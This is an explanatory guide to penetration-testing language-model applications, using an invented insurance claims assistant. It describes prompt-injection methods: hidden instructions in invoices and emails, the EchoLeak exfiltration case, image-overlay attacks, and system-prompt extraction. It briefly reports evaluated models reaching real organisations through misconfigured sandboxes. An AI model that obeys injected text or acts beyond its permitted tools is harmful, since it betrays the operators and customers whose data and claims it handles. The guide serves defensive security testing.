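# Penetration testing of AI applications: combining expert findings with repeated measurement

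## What an AI application is and what a penetration test of one must show

An AI application is a language model together with the prompts, data sources, tools and software around it. Examples include customer-service chatbots and assistants that search a company's files. In a penetration test, testers attack the application with the owner's consent, looking for ways an attacker could make it do harm, and show the owner how each one works. Penetration testing is older than language models, but AI applications are a newer kind of target. Their behaviour comes partly from a trained model, so they can fail badly without anybody breaking into anything.

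Most of the concern is about prompt injection, an attack in which text that reaches the model contains instructions its operator never meant it to follow. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, kept prompt injection first on its 2026 list for language-model applications and ranked disclosure of sensitive information second, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

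### The processing chain

The processing chain is the path data takes through an AI application, and an attack can enter or do damage at any stage. In an invented example, an insurer runs a claims assistant on its website, where customers describe an accident, upload a repair invoice and ask about the progress of their claim. The insurer allows only human claims handlers to approve payments.

The chain starts with input, here the customer's typed message and the text that software extracts from the invoice. In prompt assembly, the application joins this input to the insurer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the earlier turns of the conversation. In retrieval, it searches the insurer's records for relevant passages, such as the policy terms and old letters about the same claim, and adds them to the prompt. The model then generates text from the whole prompt. Some of that text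 may be a request to use a tool, a function that other software carries out, such as looking up a policy or changing a claim's status. The application adds the tool's result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. In output handling, the last step, the application sends the finished text to a web page, a handler's screen or another program that acts on it.

Testers who look only at the model miss most of this. *Pentest of AI/LLM Systems* (2026), by the German security firm usd AG, describes recurring weaknesses along the whole chain. The model can reach any data source that retrieval can search, so an attacker potentially can too. Tools often have far-reaching privileges. Some attackers only want to run up the computing bill. Ordinary web vulnerabilities also remain, and the firm thinks they are more likely when developers work in a hurry.

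Later stages can also change how much harm a flawed output does. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that a downstream control may neutralise a flawed output, while a subtly flawed output may become severe only once a tool or a person acts on it. For example, a wrong sentence about a claim is only a nuisance if a handler checks it on a screen, but it leads to a payment if a tool acts on it directly.

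### One text for instructions and data

The model receives the insurer's instructions, the customer's words, the invoice and the retrieved letters as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which a language model processes text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C explains the consequence by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a carelessly written application passes them to the database, which runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine keeps commands and data apart and never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts a likely next token from all the text so far, and a sentence's origin is at best one more clue. David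 C concludes that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as fully as they can SQL injection.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues put it less strongly. They cite two research efforts, Instruction Hierarchy and StruQ, that try to give trusted instructions a higher rank or a separate structure, and they call the separation fragile and hard to validate rather than impossible. David C sees such methods as additions to a technology that does not itself make this separation, and is even more wary of filters that block known attack phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. On either view, the presence of a defence is poor evidence that it works in a given application, so a tester has to attack it to find out.

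In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the application to override what its operator intended. A claimant might use the invented assistant's chat box to try to get a claim marked as approved. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instructions in content that the application later reads, such as an email or a document. David C's example is a job applicant who hides text in a CV, knowing that a recruiter's model will score it. A dishonest garage could do the same to the invented insurer by printing instructions in very pale type on its invoices. An honest customer would then upload the invoice, so the garage would never need to open the assistant. Testers therefore look for every trust boundary, a point where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of the system.

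The harm from a successful injection depends largely on the model's tools. Security engineers call a program with legitimate powers a "confused deputy" when an outsider tricks it into using those powers on the outsider's behalf. David C advises assuming the worst case, that a successful injection amounts to giving the attacker direct access to every tool the model can call.

### What conventional penetration testing contributes

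Penetration testing is an established way to gather evidence about such suspicions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Special Publication 800-115; Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) describes it as testing in which assessors imitate real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. The guide divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, with reporting done alongside the other phases.

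During planning, before any attack, the assessors and the owner agree in writing which systems are in scope and which are off limits (the guide's example is a payroll database too critical to test). They also agree on which activities the owner forbids and what happens if the test causes an incident or finds a real intruder. The document protects both sides, since an organisation's policies usually prohibit what a penetration tester does.

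The attack phase distinguishes a penetration test from a vulnerability scan, which only reports that a weakness may exist. Testers exploit the weakness to confirm it. One weakness is often not enough, so they combine several, and after each success they return to discovery to find what else they can now reach. Scarfone and colleagues also want testers who gain access to analyse what information an attacker could read, change or remove. Throughout the test, testers log the time, tester, source and target machines, tool and command for every action.

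That log also helps the owner check whether a repair to the weakness worked. According to the guide, testers can verify a fix only by repeating the original test exactly. This is straightforward with SQL injection, but with a language model an identical test can give a different result even when nobody has repaired anything.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

*Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection* (Selvi, 2024) describes a demonstration from April 2024, using models that are now outdated. Selvi, who worked at the security firm NCC Group, used OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out prompts. The user input tried to override the operator's instructions so that the answer would always be "Secure". The model answered "Insecure", and a tester used to working with databases would have concluded that the application resists the attack. When Selvi repeated the identical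 input, the injection succeeded. One prompt cannot establish a success rate, but this example shows that one failed attempt is very weak evidence that an application resists an attack.

The cause is sampling, and newer models generate text in the same way. At each step the model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score, *z*. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The temperature setting, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores:

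p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that only two tokens are possible at the point where a model either refuses or complies. In this invented example, the token that begins a refusal scores 2 and the token that begins compliance scores 0. At T = 1, the compliant token has a probability of 0.12, so the attack looks blocked in about seven runs out of eight. At T = 0.5, the probability falls to 0.02. At T = 0, the software picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so a single different draw can change the whole answer.

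On a hosted service, some variation remains even with the temperature set to zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to rounding. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, whereas 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a tester cannot control. Identical requests can therefore produce slightly different token scores, and when the top two scores are nearly equal, the model can pick a different token.

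*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often temperature and random seed (the number that fixes the draws) change a model's response to a harmful request. Four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters received 876 harmful requests, each under 20 combinations of temperature and seed. Another language model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, 5 to 12% did. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.

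These percentages do not carry over to a commercial claims assistant. The models were small, the harmful requests were made directly, without injection, and some of the flips came from the labelling, as two judge models agreed on only 89.1% of the answers they both labelled. Still, requests for copyrighted text, where harm is debatable, were by far the least stable, with 89.3% of them below Larsen's stability threshold, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. An injected instruction that resembles routine office work may well be similarly ambiguous.

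Repeating a test averages out random variation in the model's responses, but it doesn't account for changes to the system. Retrieval may return different passages after someone files a new letter, and in a long conversation the same question follows different text. The provider may replace the model, or the insurer may edit its instructions. Even a hundred repeats give no assurance about a model introduced later, so testers have to record the state of the system with each result.

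### What counts as penetration

An attack on an AI application that works one time in eight may leave no stolen password or altered file. Whether it counts as penetration then depends partly on how the term is defined. In July 2026, Allahbakhsh and colleagues proposed defining penetration as feasibly inducing AI-governed behaviour that violates an operational objective under an explicit threat model.

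An operational objective is an outcome or constraint the system must preserve even under attack, such as the invented insurer's rule about human approval. AI-governed behaviour is everything the model materially shapes, including tool calls and summaries. The threat model is a description of who the attacker is and what they can reach, and an attack is "feasible" only if that attacker could carry it out. For example, altering the model's internal parameters is feasible for an attacker who has broken into the place where the company stores them, but it doesn't count as a finding if the attacker has only the public chat window.

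The paper's running example is an assistant in a security operations centre, the office where staff watch for intrusions. An attacker plants instructions in content that the assistant later retrieves, causing it to downgrade a serious incident so that no analyst sees it. The centre has failed to do its job, even though every server and password is intact. Conventional break-ins still count under the definition, as one path among others.

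Plenty of bad behaviour does not count. If the claims assistant misreads a blurred invoice and quotes the wrong figure, no attacker induced the mistake, and it belongs with quality assurance. Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish five outcomes of a test, here with cases from the invented insurer:

| Outcome | What the tester established | Invented claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | A feasible path that induces a violation repeatedly, or often enough | Text on an invoice gets claims approved without a handler |
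| Conditional penetration | A violation only under particular configurations or permissions | The attack works only while the status tool has administrator rights |
| Behavioural susceptibility | Attacker influence, but no violated objective so far | Text on an invoice changes the wording of a summary and nothing else |
| Non-security model failure | Wrong behaviour with no feasible attack path | The assistant misreads a blurred invoice |
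| No observed penetration | No violation in the scenarios tested | None of the test invoices affects a claim |

The proposal is conceptual, with one worked scenario and no experiments, and it leaves much to judgement. The attacker must succeed "reliably enough", but the paper sets no threshold and adds that even a moderate probability may matter where the consequence is severe. The proposal also depends heavily on specific objectives. If the insurer has written only that its assistant should be trustworthy, testers could count almost any odd answer as a violation, or none. That is presumably why the proposed six-step workflow begins with the objectives.

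Much of the same work is also called AI red teaming, and usage varies. usd AG treats the terms as overlapping and says the difference lies in how structured and verifiable the method is. It reports that "AI red teaming" is becoming the international label, while German-speaking clients mostly ask for a "pentest". In an undated explainer, SC Media distinguishes the two much more sharply, defining penetration testing as attacks on code and infrastructure, and red teaming as attacks on the model's training, behaviour and integrations. SC Media also argues that the standard penetration testing method does not transfer to AI because results vary between runs. Results do vary, but that is a reason to repeat the test and report a rate. The distinction is also hard to apply in practice, since an attack that uses an invoice to get a tool to change a claim fits both definitions.

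### Expert analysis and repeated measurement

An expert would follow that invoice through the chain. Text extraction keeps the pale print, prompt assembly puts it next to the insurer's instructions, and the status tool accepts a change without checking that a handler asked for it. The insurer then knows what can happen, how and why, and that it could add a check inside the tool to fix the problem. Scarfone and colleagues observed that, for ordinary software, manual analysis can find new or obscure vulnerabilities that scanners miss, though far more slowly. The expert's analysis does not establish whether the attack works every other time or once in two hundred attempts.

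usd AG's testers answer that by repeating and varying an attack systematically, which also shows under which conditions the answer changes. They report figures such as the attack success rate (the share of trials that succeed) and pass@k (the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds). But without an attack path, a rate doesn't show the insurer what to repair. The rate may also be wrong, because language models make up plausible output that, Selvi warns, can pass for a successful attack. For instance, a model that appears to reveal its hidden instructions may have invented them, so someone has to compare them with the real system prompt before counting the attack as a success.

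## Setting the objectives, the scope and the test environment

Allahbakhsh and colleagues place four of their six steps before the first attack. The testers define the operational objectives, map the behaviour that the model shapes, identify where an attacker could influence that behaviour, and decide what will count as a failure. They then run attack scenarios and report the evidence. This workflow starts from the system's purpose and works backwards, whereas a conventional test often starts from assets such as servers and accounts and looks for weaknesses in them. Servers and accounts are still in scope.

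### From a vague aim to a testable objective

Suppose the invented insurer tells its testers only that the claims assistant should be "safe". To make that testable, they start from a harm the insurer clearly wants to avoid, a payment that no claims handler agreed to. The claims database records the status of every claim, so the testers can turn the aim into a rule they can check: no claim may change to "approved" unless the database also holds a handler's confirmation of it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues write the objective for their security-centre assistant in the same form. The assistant must not downgrade or close a serious incident until a human analyst has confirmed the decision.

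These rules are hard constraints, but an objective can also be a threshold. For instance, the insurer might accept that an attacker can keep a fraud warning out of the assistant's summary in fewer than one claim in a thousand. The choice affects how much testing is needed. A single well-documented violation shows that the approval rule can fail, but showing that omissions stay below one in a thousand takes thousands of trials.

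The rule also has to allow harmless variation. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), by the security firm NVISO, notes that an ordinary software test compares the result with one expected value, such as a discount of 10 on an order of 100. A model that summarises the same meeting twice, however, may produce three bullet points and then two paragraphs, and both may be fine. NVISO therefore recommends checking whether the behaviour stays within bounds. The approval rule works this way because it depends only on the database, not on the assistant's wording. NVISO adds that a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero make a run easier to reproduce, but the model can still break the rule under those settings.

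### The invented assistant and its data flow

The invented assistant answers customers in the website chat and reads the emails and attachments sent to the insurer's claims address. For each claim, it searches the policy documents, the customer's records and earlier correspondence. It has one tool for updating claims and another for sending email. It also writes a summary with headings, tables and links, which the claims handler opens in a browser. The system prompt contains the instruction that only handlers may approve claims.

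Testers identify the relevant behaviour by following the model's output into decisions and actions. For the approval rule, the obvious behaviour is a request to the update tool. The summary also matters, because a handler who reads that all documents are in order may confirm a claim that needed closer review. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count this as an indirect violation, in which the system shapes a human decision that defeats its purpose. The database check would not detect it, because the handler did confirm the claim. Testing for it would require a separate objective about the accuracy of summaries, which the insurer decides to leave out of this test and list as untested.

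To find where attackers can get in, usd AG's testers identify which components accept outside input, then trace where the application stores that input, enriches it or adds it to a prompt.

For example, a garage emails an insurer with an invoice attached. The insurer's mail server accepts the email, and software extracts the invoice's text, files it under the claim and adds it to the search index. The text may enter a prompt within minutes, when the assistant acknowledges the email, and again weeks later, when a handler asks for a summary. If the application also saves the assistant's summaries in the claim file, the garage's text can enter later prompts as part of what looks like the insurer's own note.

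The same questions, applied to the rest of the design, give the invented insurer this list of trust boundaries:

| Trust boundary | What crosses it | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and email to the application | Messages, attachments and their extracted text | Anyone who can write to the insurer |
| Claim file to prompt | Old correspondence and saved summaries | Customers, garages and other correspondents |
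| Model to search | Requests for policies and customer records | Anyone whose text is in the prompt |
| Model to tools | Changes to claims, and the address and text of emails | Anyone whose text is in the prompt |
| Model to the handler's browser | Formatting, links and images | Anyone whose text is in the prompt |

The threat model determines which of these an attacker can use. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want testers to document the content an attacker can influence as carefully as they document network access or login rights. The attacker in their security-centre example has no password and cannot read the system prompt or alter the model, but can still choose the wording of a web page, an email header or a file name that the assistant will later process.

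The invented insurer includes two attackers in its threat model, a customer with a valid policy and a dishonest garage with no account. It excludes an employee who can edit the policy documents and anyone who has broken into the model provider. Excluding them saves time but is not a judgement of how dangerous they are. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of its online AI Exchange, recommends that testers report the threats and data sources they did not test, and treats gaps in coverage as findings.

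### Three objectives and their failure criteria

A failure criterion turns an objective into something a tester can observe. The fictional insurer sets three objectives and writes down the near misses, so that nobody has to argue about them after seeing the results.

| Objective | Counts as a failure | Does not count by itself |
|---|---|---|
| No claim becomes "approved" without a handler's confirmation | The database shows an approved test claim with no matching confirmation | The assistant tells a customer that a claim is approved, but its status has not changed |
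| One customer's data never enters a prompt, answer or email about another customer's claim | A marker from one test customer's record appears in another customer's prompt, answer or email | Plausible personal details that match no record |
| Opening a summary never makes the handler's browser run code or contact an outside server | The test browser runs a harmless test script or requests an address that the testers control | The summary displays a script as ordinary text |

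OWASP counts it as a failure if a search brings the wrong customer's record into the prompt, even if the model never mentions it, because the data has already crossed the trust boundary. This is debatable, since one could argue that no harm has occurred, but it seems right for this application. The model may reveal the record in another run, so relying on it not to do so is a poor substitute for a permission check in the search software.

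The false approval in the chat is harder to dismiss than the table suggests. In a similar case, OWASP asks whether a price that a user persuaded a chatbot to quote would be legally binding. If the insurer's lawyers think a customer could rely on the assistant's false approval, the test needs a separate objective for it.

### Checks along the chain

A plan with good objectives can still skip part of the processing chain. To guard against this, Bahmad (2026), who manages penetration testers at NVISO, in *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow* proposes checks at three points: input, where a request arrives; processing, where the application assembles what the model will read; and output, where the model's text or tool request leaves. In a hypothetical example, the developers of a support chatbot attack the chat box thoroughly and scan the answers for passwords and personal data, but they never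 test the route through the knowledge base. An attacker then adds a document there, and an ordinary question from a user brings it into the prompt.

EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft disclosed in June 2025, was a real case of this kind. As Bahmad describes it, the attacker emailed hidden instructions to a victim. Copilot later retrieved the email, and the attack sent data from Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services to addresses the attacker controlled. The victim did not have to click anything. The invented assistant also reads email from strangers and searches private records, so its testers should spend plenty of time on the same route.

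At the input, the insurer can limit the length and number of messages and check who is logged in. During processing, it can check that every retrieved record belongs to the customer whose claim is open, and that the claim number in a tool request comes from the session rather than from an email. At the output, it can look for personal data and unexpected email addresses. The testers then attack each check.

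The defences will not all be equally strong. Bahmad recommends searching retrieved documents for text that resembles instructions, which has much the same weakness as any filter for known attack phrases. The check on who owns a record is stronger because it doesn't depend on how the attacker words anything. The order of the steps also matters. In Bahmad's explanation, the check on retrieved text runs before the model is called, but his sample code calls the model first. A team that copied the code would notice a malicious document only after the model had read it.

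### How much access the testers need

Testers' access determines whether they can examine the processing stage. In a black-box test, they have only what an outside attacker would have. In a grey-box test, the owner also gives them some inside information or access, such as logs, test accounts or a description of the design. In a white-box test, they can also read the source code and configuration and test components directly.

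usd AG considers a purely black-box test "particularly inefficient" for language models because their behaviour varies. The firm sells the alternative, a joint analysis of the architecture with the client, but some simple arithmetic supports its view. Suppose, in an invented example, that the search brings a malicious invoice into the prompt in one run out of four, and that the model obeys the invoice in one out of five of those runs. The attack then works in one run out of twenty. A black-box tester who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no success at all. Even worse, that tester can't tell whether the text extraction, the search, the model or the tool got in the way.

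A tester with search logs has a 99.7% chance of seeing the invoice reach the prompt at least once in those 20 runs, and seeing it is a reason to continue. A tester who can put the invoice's text into the prompt every time has only a 1% chance of 20 failures in a row. Doing so measures only how the model responds to the text, so it overstates how often the full attack works. OWASP recommends sending a test document through the real intake process and confirming that the search finds it before testing whether the model acts on it.

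Inside access can also make repeated trials unnecessary. OWASP suggests bypassing the model and sending crafted requests to the software that controls access to a tool. That software normally responds the same way to the same request, so a few requests can show whether the invented update tool checks for a handler's confirmation. OWASP does not regard the rule as enforced if it exists only in the system prompt.

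| Access | What the testers have | What it reveals | Cost when behaviour varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The public chat and the claims email address | What an outsider can achieve without help | Many trials, and failures that are hard to explain |
| Grey-box | Also test accounts, a data-flow diagram, the system prompt, and logs of searches and tool requests | The stage at which an attack stops | Fewer wasted trials, but the owner has to prepare accounts and logs |
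| White-box | Also source code, full configuration and direct access to components | Missing checks, including ones that no attack has reached yet | Few trials for ordinary software checks, but the most expert time |

Giving testers more access is not always worthwhile. Reading code takes time, the owner has to trust the testers with confidential material, and the provider's model usually stays closed to everyone. If testers find an attack that relies on knowledge no outsider has, they also have to show that an attacker in the threat model could discover or guess that knowledge.

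Clients can easily provide some information that testers would struggle to find from outside. For its tests of output handling, the security testing firm AppSec Labs asks clients to identify everything that consumes the model's output, including logs, notifications and generated documents. It also asks for a reliable way to influence that output, usually an injection that already works, so testers can concentrate on what happens afterwards. The fictional insurer chooses grey-box access and also provides the source code of its two tools.

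### What the published guides provide

Several published guides can help the insurer fill in the plan, though they differ in how directly they deal with variation between runs.

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, first published in November 2025, is mainly a catalogue of 32 named tests, with a chapter on threat modelling. Fourteen of the tests cover the application, seven the model, six the infrastructure and five the data. The tests for indirect prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data apply directly to the claims assistant. Others, such as the one for biased content, belong to wider quality work. OWASP classes the guide as an incubator project, its label for early-stage work.

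OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), dated 20 October, divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, the draft open for public comment in July included rules of engagement in the planning phase, and the attack success rate and pass@k in the reporting phase. However, a team can calculate a success rate from 100 different attacks run once each and still not know how reliably any of them works.

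In the AI Exchange, OWASP tells testers to run a prompt injection test multiple times and to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. For systems that use tools, it also asks testers to include an observed reproduction rate in their findings instead of a single pass or fail.

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), takes a broader view of quality. Its voluntary guidelines cover five risks: inaccuracy, bias, undesirable content, data leakage and adversarial prompts. It separates output testing, which treats the application as a black box, from component testing, which examines its internal parts. An application can give the right answer even though its search found irrelevant documents, so output testing alone may miss a fault. IMDA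 also recommends multiple runs, even if only on part of the test set, and warns against confident conclusions when the results fluctuate. Its "red teaming" covers only the content an application produces and leaves out most of the surrounding software, so an insurer could follow that part of the kit closely without testing whether a tool checks permissions.

| Guide | What it provides | Repeated trials |
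|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Testing Guide, version 1 | A chapter on threat modelling and 32 named tests | No separate test for variation between runs |
| OWASP GenAI Red Teaming Manual, version 1.0 | An eight-phase process from planning to remediation | Emphasises reproducible findings; the July draft included the attack success rate and pass@k |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Procedures for prompt injection, retrieval and systems that use tools | Asks for multiple runs and a reported reproduction rate |
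| IMDA Starter Kit | Output and component tests for five risks | Asks for multiple runs, on a subset if necessary |
| NVISO's checkpoint approach | Checks at input, processing and output | Asks for bounds on behaviour and sets no number of runs |

The insurer can reasonably combine them. The AI Exchange is the best fit for the procedure, and the AI Testing Guide's list of tests is useful for spotting threats the plan has overlooked. The number of runs still belongs in the insurer's own plan, because it depends on how rare a failure the insurer cares about.

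### Rules of engagement

The written agreement for testing an AI application must cover more than systems and addresses. According to Allahbakhsh and colleagues, it must also state which behaviour testers may challenge, for example whether they may inject prompts, modify documents that the system will retrieve, create artificial tickets or trigger tool requests. Otherwise, testers may test only the infrastructure and miss the most likely attacks. The invented insurer lets its testers email the test mailbox, add documents to the test index and change the status of test claims. It forbids them to touch live claims or write to real customers.

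The insurer can authorise attacks on its own software, but it rents the model from a provider whose terms may restrict attempts to get around its safeguards. The provider may also suspend an account if its monitoring detects thousands of suspicious prompts. The testers should read the terms early and ask for written permission where the terms are unclear. They should also use a separate account, so that a suspension doesn't shut down the live assistant.

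The test environment needs synthetic customers, policies and claims, because a successful attack may expose them. IMDA suggests generating a larger data set from a small set of examples when good test data is scarce. The insurer should write those examples from scratch, since any taken from real claims could carry personal details into the test. Each invented customer gets a unique marker, such as a made-up reference number, to make a leak easy to recognise.

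The volume of data matters as well as its content, because a search will find the malicious invoice far more often in an index of 50 documents than in one of two million. OWASP advises placing test attacks in documthat realistic questions are likely to retrieve, including some that rank low, rather than relying on one document that always comes first. The insurer therefore needs enough ordinary correspondence in the index to compete with the attack in the search results.

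Repeated trials can become expensive. Suppose a test runs 60 variants with 50 trials each, and each trial needs four model calls at three cents per call. The 3,000 trials would cost $360. An attack that traps the assistant in a loop of tool requests could multiply that cost overnight, so the insurer sets a maximum number of calls per trial and a daily spending limit on the account.

Very rare failures take many more prompts to detect. IMDA estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts per risk. That estimate is much too low if every prompt has the same independent chance of failing, because 10,000 prompts would then miss the failure about 37% of the time. Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts. The insurer should decide early how rare a failure it has the resources to look for.

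**Stop conditions.** The plan lists the events that halt the test and names the person the testers then call. For the invented insurer, these events include the appearance of a real customer's data, an email to an address outside the test environment, a change to a live claim and any sign of a real intruder. A person may notice such an event during a manual test, but automated trials can run all night, so the test software has to detect these events and stop.

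### Enforcing the scope technically

Written rules bind the testers but not the model. In evaluations disclosed in July and August 2026, models from Anthropic and Meta reached real organisations because the test environments were misconfigured. Those evaluations measured how well the models could hack and were not penetration tests of applications. The claims assistant also has far narrower tools than a model in a hacking exercise. But in both situations, a model chooses actions that nobody has approved individually, and a gap in the environment can give a test action real consequences.

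An instruction in the prompt to stay inside the test network would be a weak safeguard, especially in this kind of test, because the testers are trying to make the model violate its instructions and may get it to violate that one too. Software that the model cannot override has to limit which systems the assistant can reach.

For the invented insurer, this means a separate copy of the application on a network that blocks all outgoing connections except those to the model provider. The email tool connects to a mail server that stores every message and delivers none. The tools use passwords that do not work on the live systems, so a tool that connects to the wrong address still cannot change a real claim. The handler's test browser runs on the same closed network, because a link or image in a summary could otherwise carry data out.

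Some AI providers offer web search or code execution that runs on their own computers, which the insurer's firewall cannot control. If the live assistant does not use these functions, the insurer should switch them off for the test account. If it does, the testers need a controlled substitute.

Isolation can also hide successful attacks. If the firewall silently drops a request to an outside server, the testers may record a failure when the attack would have worked in production. They can avoid this by running a server inside the test network that stands in for the attacker's server and logs every request. OWASP wants test attacks to enter through the application's normal interface, so that they meet the same filters as real ones. The testers record any remaining differences from production, such as the size of the index, in the plan as limits on what the results can show.

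Before attacking anything, the testers check that the test environment is isolated. They request an outside web page from each machine, send an email to an address they own and try the test passwords on a live system. All three should fail. They then process a few ordinary claims and check that the assistant finds the right policy, that its summary opens correctly and that a handler can approve a claim. OWASP recommends confirming that controls work under normal conditions, because otherwise testers cannot tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked.

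## Testing prompts, uploaded content and retrieval by hand

Once the test environment works, the testers record how the fictional claims assistant normally behaves, so they can recognise a change when they later plant an instruction. They upload several realistic invoices, a few times each, and note which records the search returns, what the summaries contain and which tool requests the model makes.

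The testers then form a hypothesis about one trust boundary, for example that text a garage prints on its invoice can make the model request approval of a claim. They change one thing at a time and write down what each result rules out. The results here are invented:

| Only change from the previous test | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| None (an ordinary invoice) | A correct summary and no tool request | That the model requests approval for any invoice of this kind |
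| Add a made-up word in pale print | The word appears in the prompt | That text extraction drops pale print |
| Replace the word with a harmless sentence about approvals | No tool request | That any mention of approval triggers the request |
| Turn the sentence into an instruction | The model requests approval in three runs out of five | That the topic or the layout alone explains the request |

An attack that works in one run out of five on average will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so the testers write "not observed in five runs" rather than "blocked". For each run, they save the account, the retrieved passages, the full prompt and any tool requests.

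### Direct input

A customer's message appears in the same prompt as the insurer's instructions and can interfere with them. Testers claim authority that the account does not have, present a forbidden action as fiction, disguise a request through translation or encoding, or build up to a forbidden request over many messages. OWASP recommends testing single messages and long conversations separately, since a restriction that holds in the first message may fail by the tenth.

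Long conversations make it harder to change only one thing. When a tester retypes the same ten messages, the assistant's answers differ and become part of the later prompts. If the application allows it, testers save the conversation just before the message they want to vary and try each version from that point.

Many applications also have a filter in front of the model. OWASP points out that swapping in synonyms or changing the encoding largely tests that filter. The filter's log shows whether a message reached the model. If it did not, the test does not show how the model would have responded.

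The best proof of a weakness is a record outside the conversation, such as a logged tool request or another test customer's marker in the prompt. The most common false alarm is an assistant saying it took an action when it did not. It is also not a leak if customers get the assistant to reveal details of their own claims.

An expert can also choose each question based on the last answer, which a fixed list of attacks does not allow. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that removes text copied from protected documents. The filter stopped all copying of 20-token passages, but an automated attacker with three questions, each adapted to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from an 8-billion-parameter model. Looking only for copied wording would have missed this leak, so testers should also ask about individual facts in the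 test records.

### System-prompt disclosure

A model can repeat or paraphrase its system prompt because the prompt is part of the text it processes. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a study of 14,904 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users customize with their own instructions, in which 92.2% were vulnerable to system prompt leakage.

How much a leaked system prompt matters depends on what it contains. According to OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, operators should not treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. A password in the prompt is a serious weakness, and so is a bank's transaction limit that exists nowhere else. The invented insurer gave its testers the prompt, so they can read it for such problems. The line saying that only handlers may approve claims gives an attacker a hint, but disclosing it violates none of the insurer's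 three objectives. The testers note it and check later whether the update tool enforces the rule.

A common false alarm is a "system prompt" that the model has made up. *Just Ask* (2026) used a software agent to question 41 models and counted an extraction as successful if repeated and differently worded attempts produced similar answers. By that measure, all 41 models disclosed their prompts, but only 2% of the extractions were verbatim, and 68% contained little beyond a basic identity and general guidelines to be helpful and harmless. Eleven models named the wrong developer.

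Agreement between answers is weak evidence that a model has revealed its actual prompt, because a model that learned a standard description of itself in training may repeat it whatever its prompt contains. The researchers defend their method partly by comparing one result with the prompt xAI had published for Grok, and the two were very similar. That is good evidence about Grok, but it does not validate the vague answers from other models.

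Differences between copies of a leaked prompt do not prove that one is made up, either. *AISPA* (2026), a study of collections of leaked prompts, describes two copies of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt, one with 102,000 characters and the other with 237,000. The longer copy also included the model's tool definitions. Companies also update their prompts, so two genuine copies from different dates may have little text in common.

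Word-overlap scores can be misleading when used to compare an answer with the real prompt. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the real prompt is an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise coming meetings. A version with instructions to refuse all of this scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a common overlap measure, while a correct restatement in a different format scored 27.

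A more reliable method is to put a random string in the test copy's system prompt and nowhere else. If the string appears in an answer, the model cannot have guessed it. The model may still paraphrase the rest of the prompt without repeating the string, so testers also look for specific rules that an outsider would be unlikely to guess.

### Uploaded files and images

An upload can contain text that software reads but a person overlooks, such as pale print, a file name or a line over a photograph. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a retailer's refund application where customers upload a picture of their invoice. The application checks for a record of the purchase and sends anything unusual to a person. When Kroll's testers laid text over the invoice image, the application approved the refund immediately instead of sending it for manual review. Kroll, a consultancy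 that sells such tests, did not publish the number of attempts or any logs.

To prove this kind of weakness in the claims assistant, testers prepare three versions of an invoice. One is clean, one has the attack text, and one has harmless text of the same length in the same place. If only the attack text changes the outcome, and does so more than once, the instruction in that text is the likely cause.

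The harmless version helps testers rule out reading errors, the usual false alarm. Text laid over an image may cover a price or a date, and the application may then make a wrong decision without following any instruction. If the software extracts text first, testers can check that text for errors. Some models read the image directly and produce no extracted text to check, so comparing the versions matters more.

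The programs that open PDFs, office documents and scans can have ordinary vulnerabilities. OWASP recommends sending malformed and oversized files through every upload route. If a damaged PDF crashes the extraction software, the testers have a conventional finding that they can prove without using the model.

### Stored conversation memory

Some applications save facts or summaries from one conversation and add them to later prompts, as the invented assistant does with its summaries. A successful injection can then outlast the conversation and may affect someone else.

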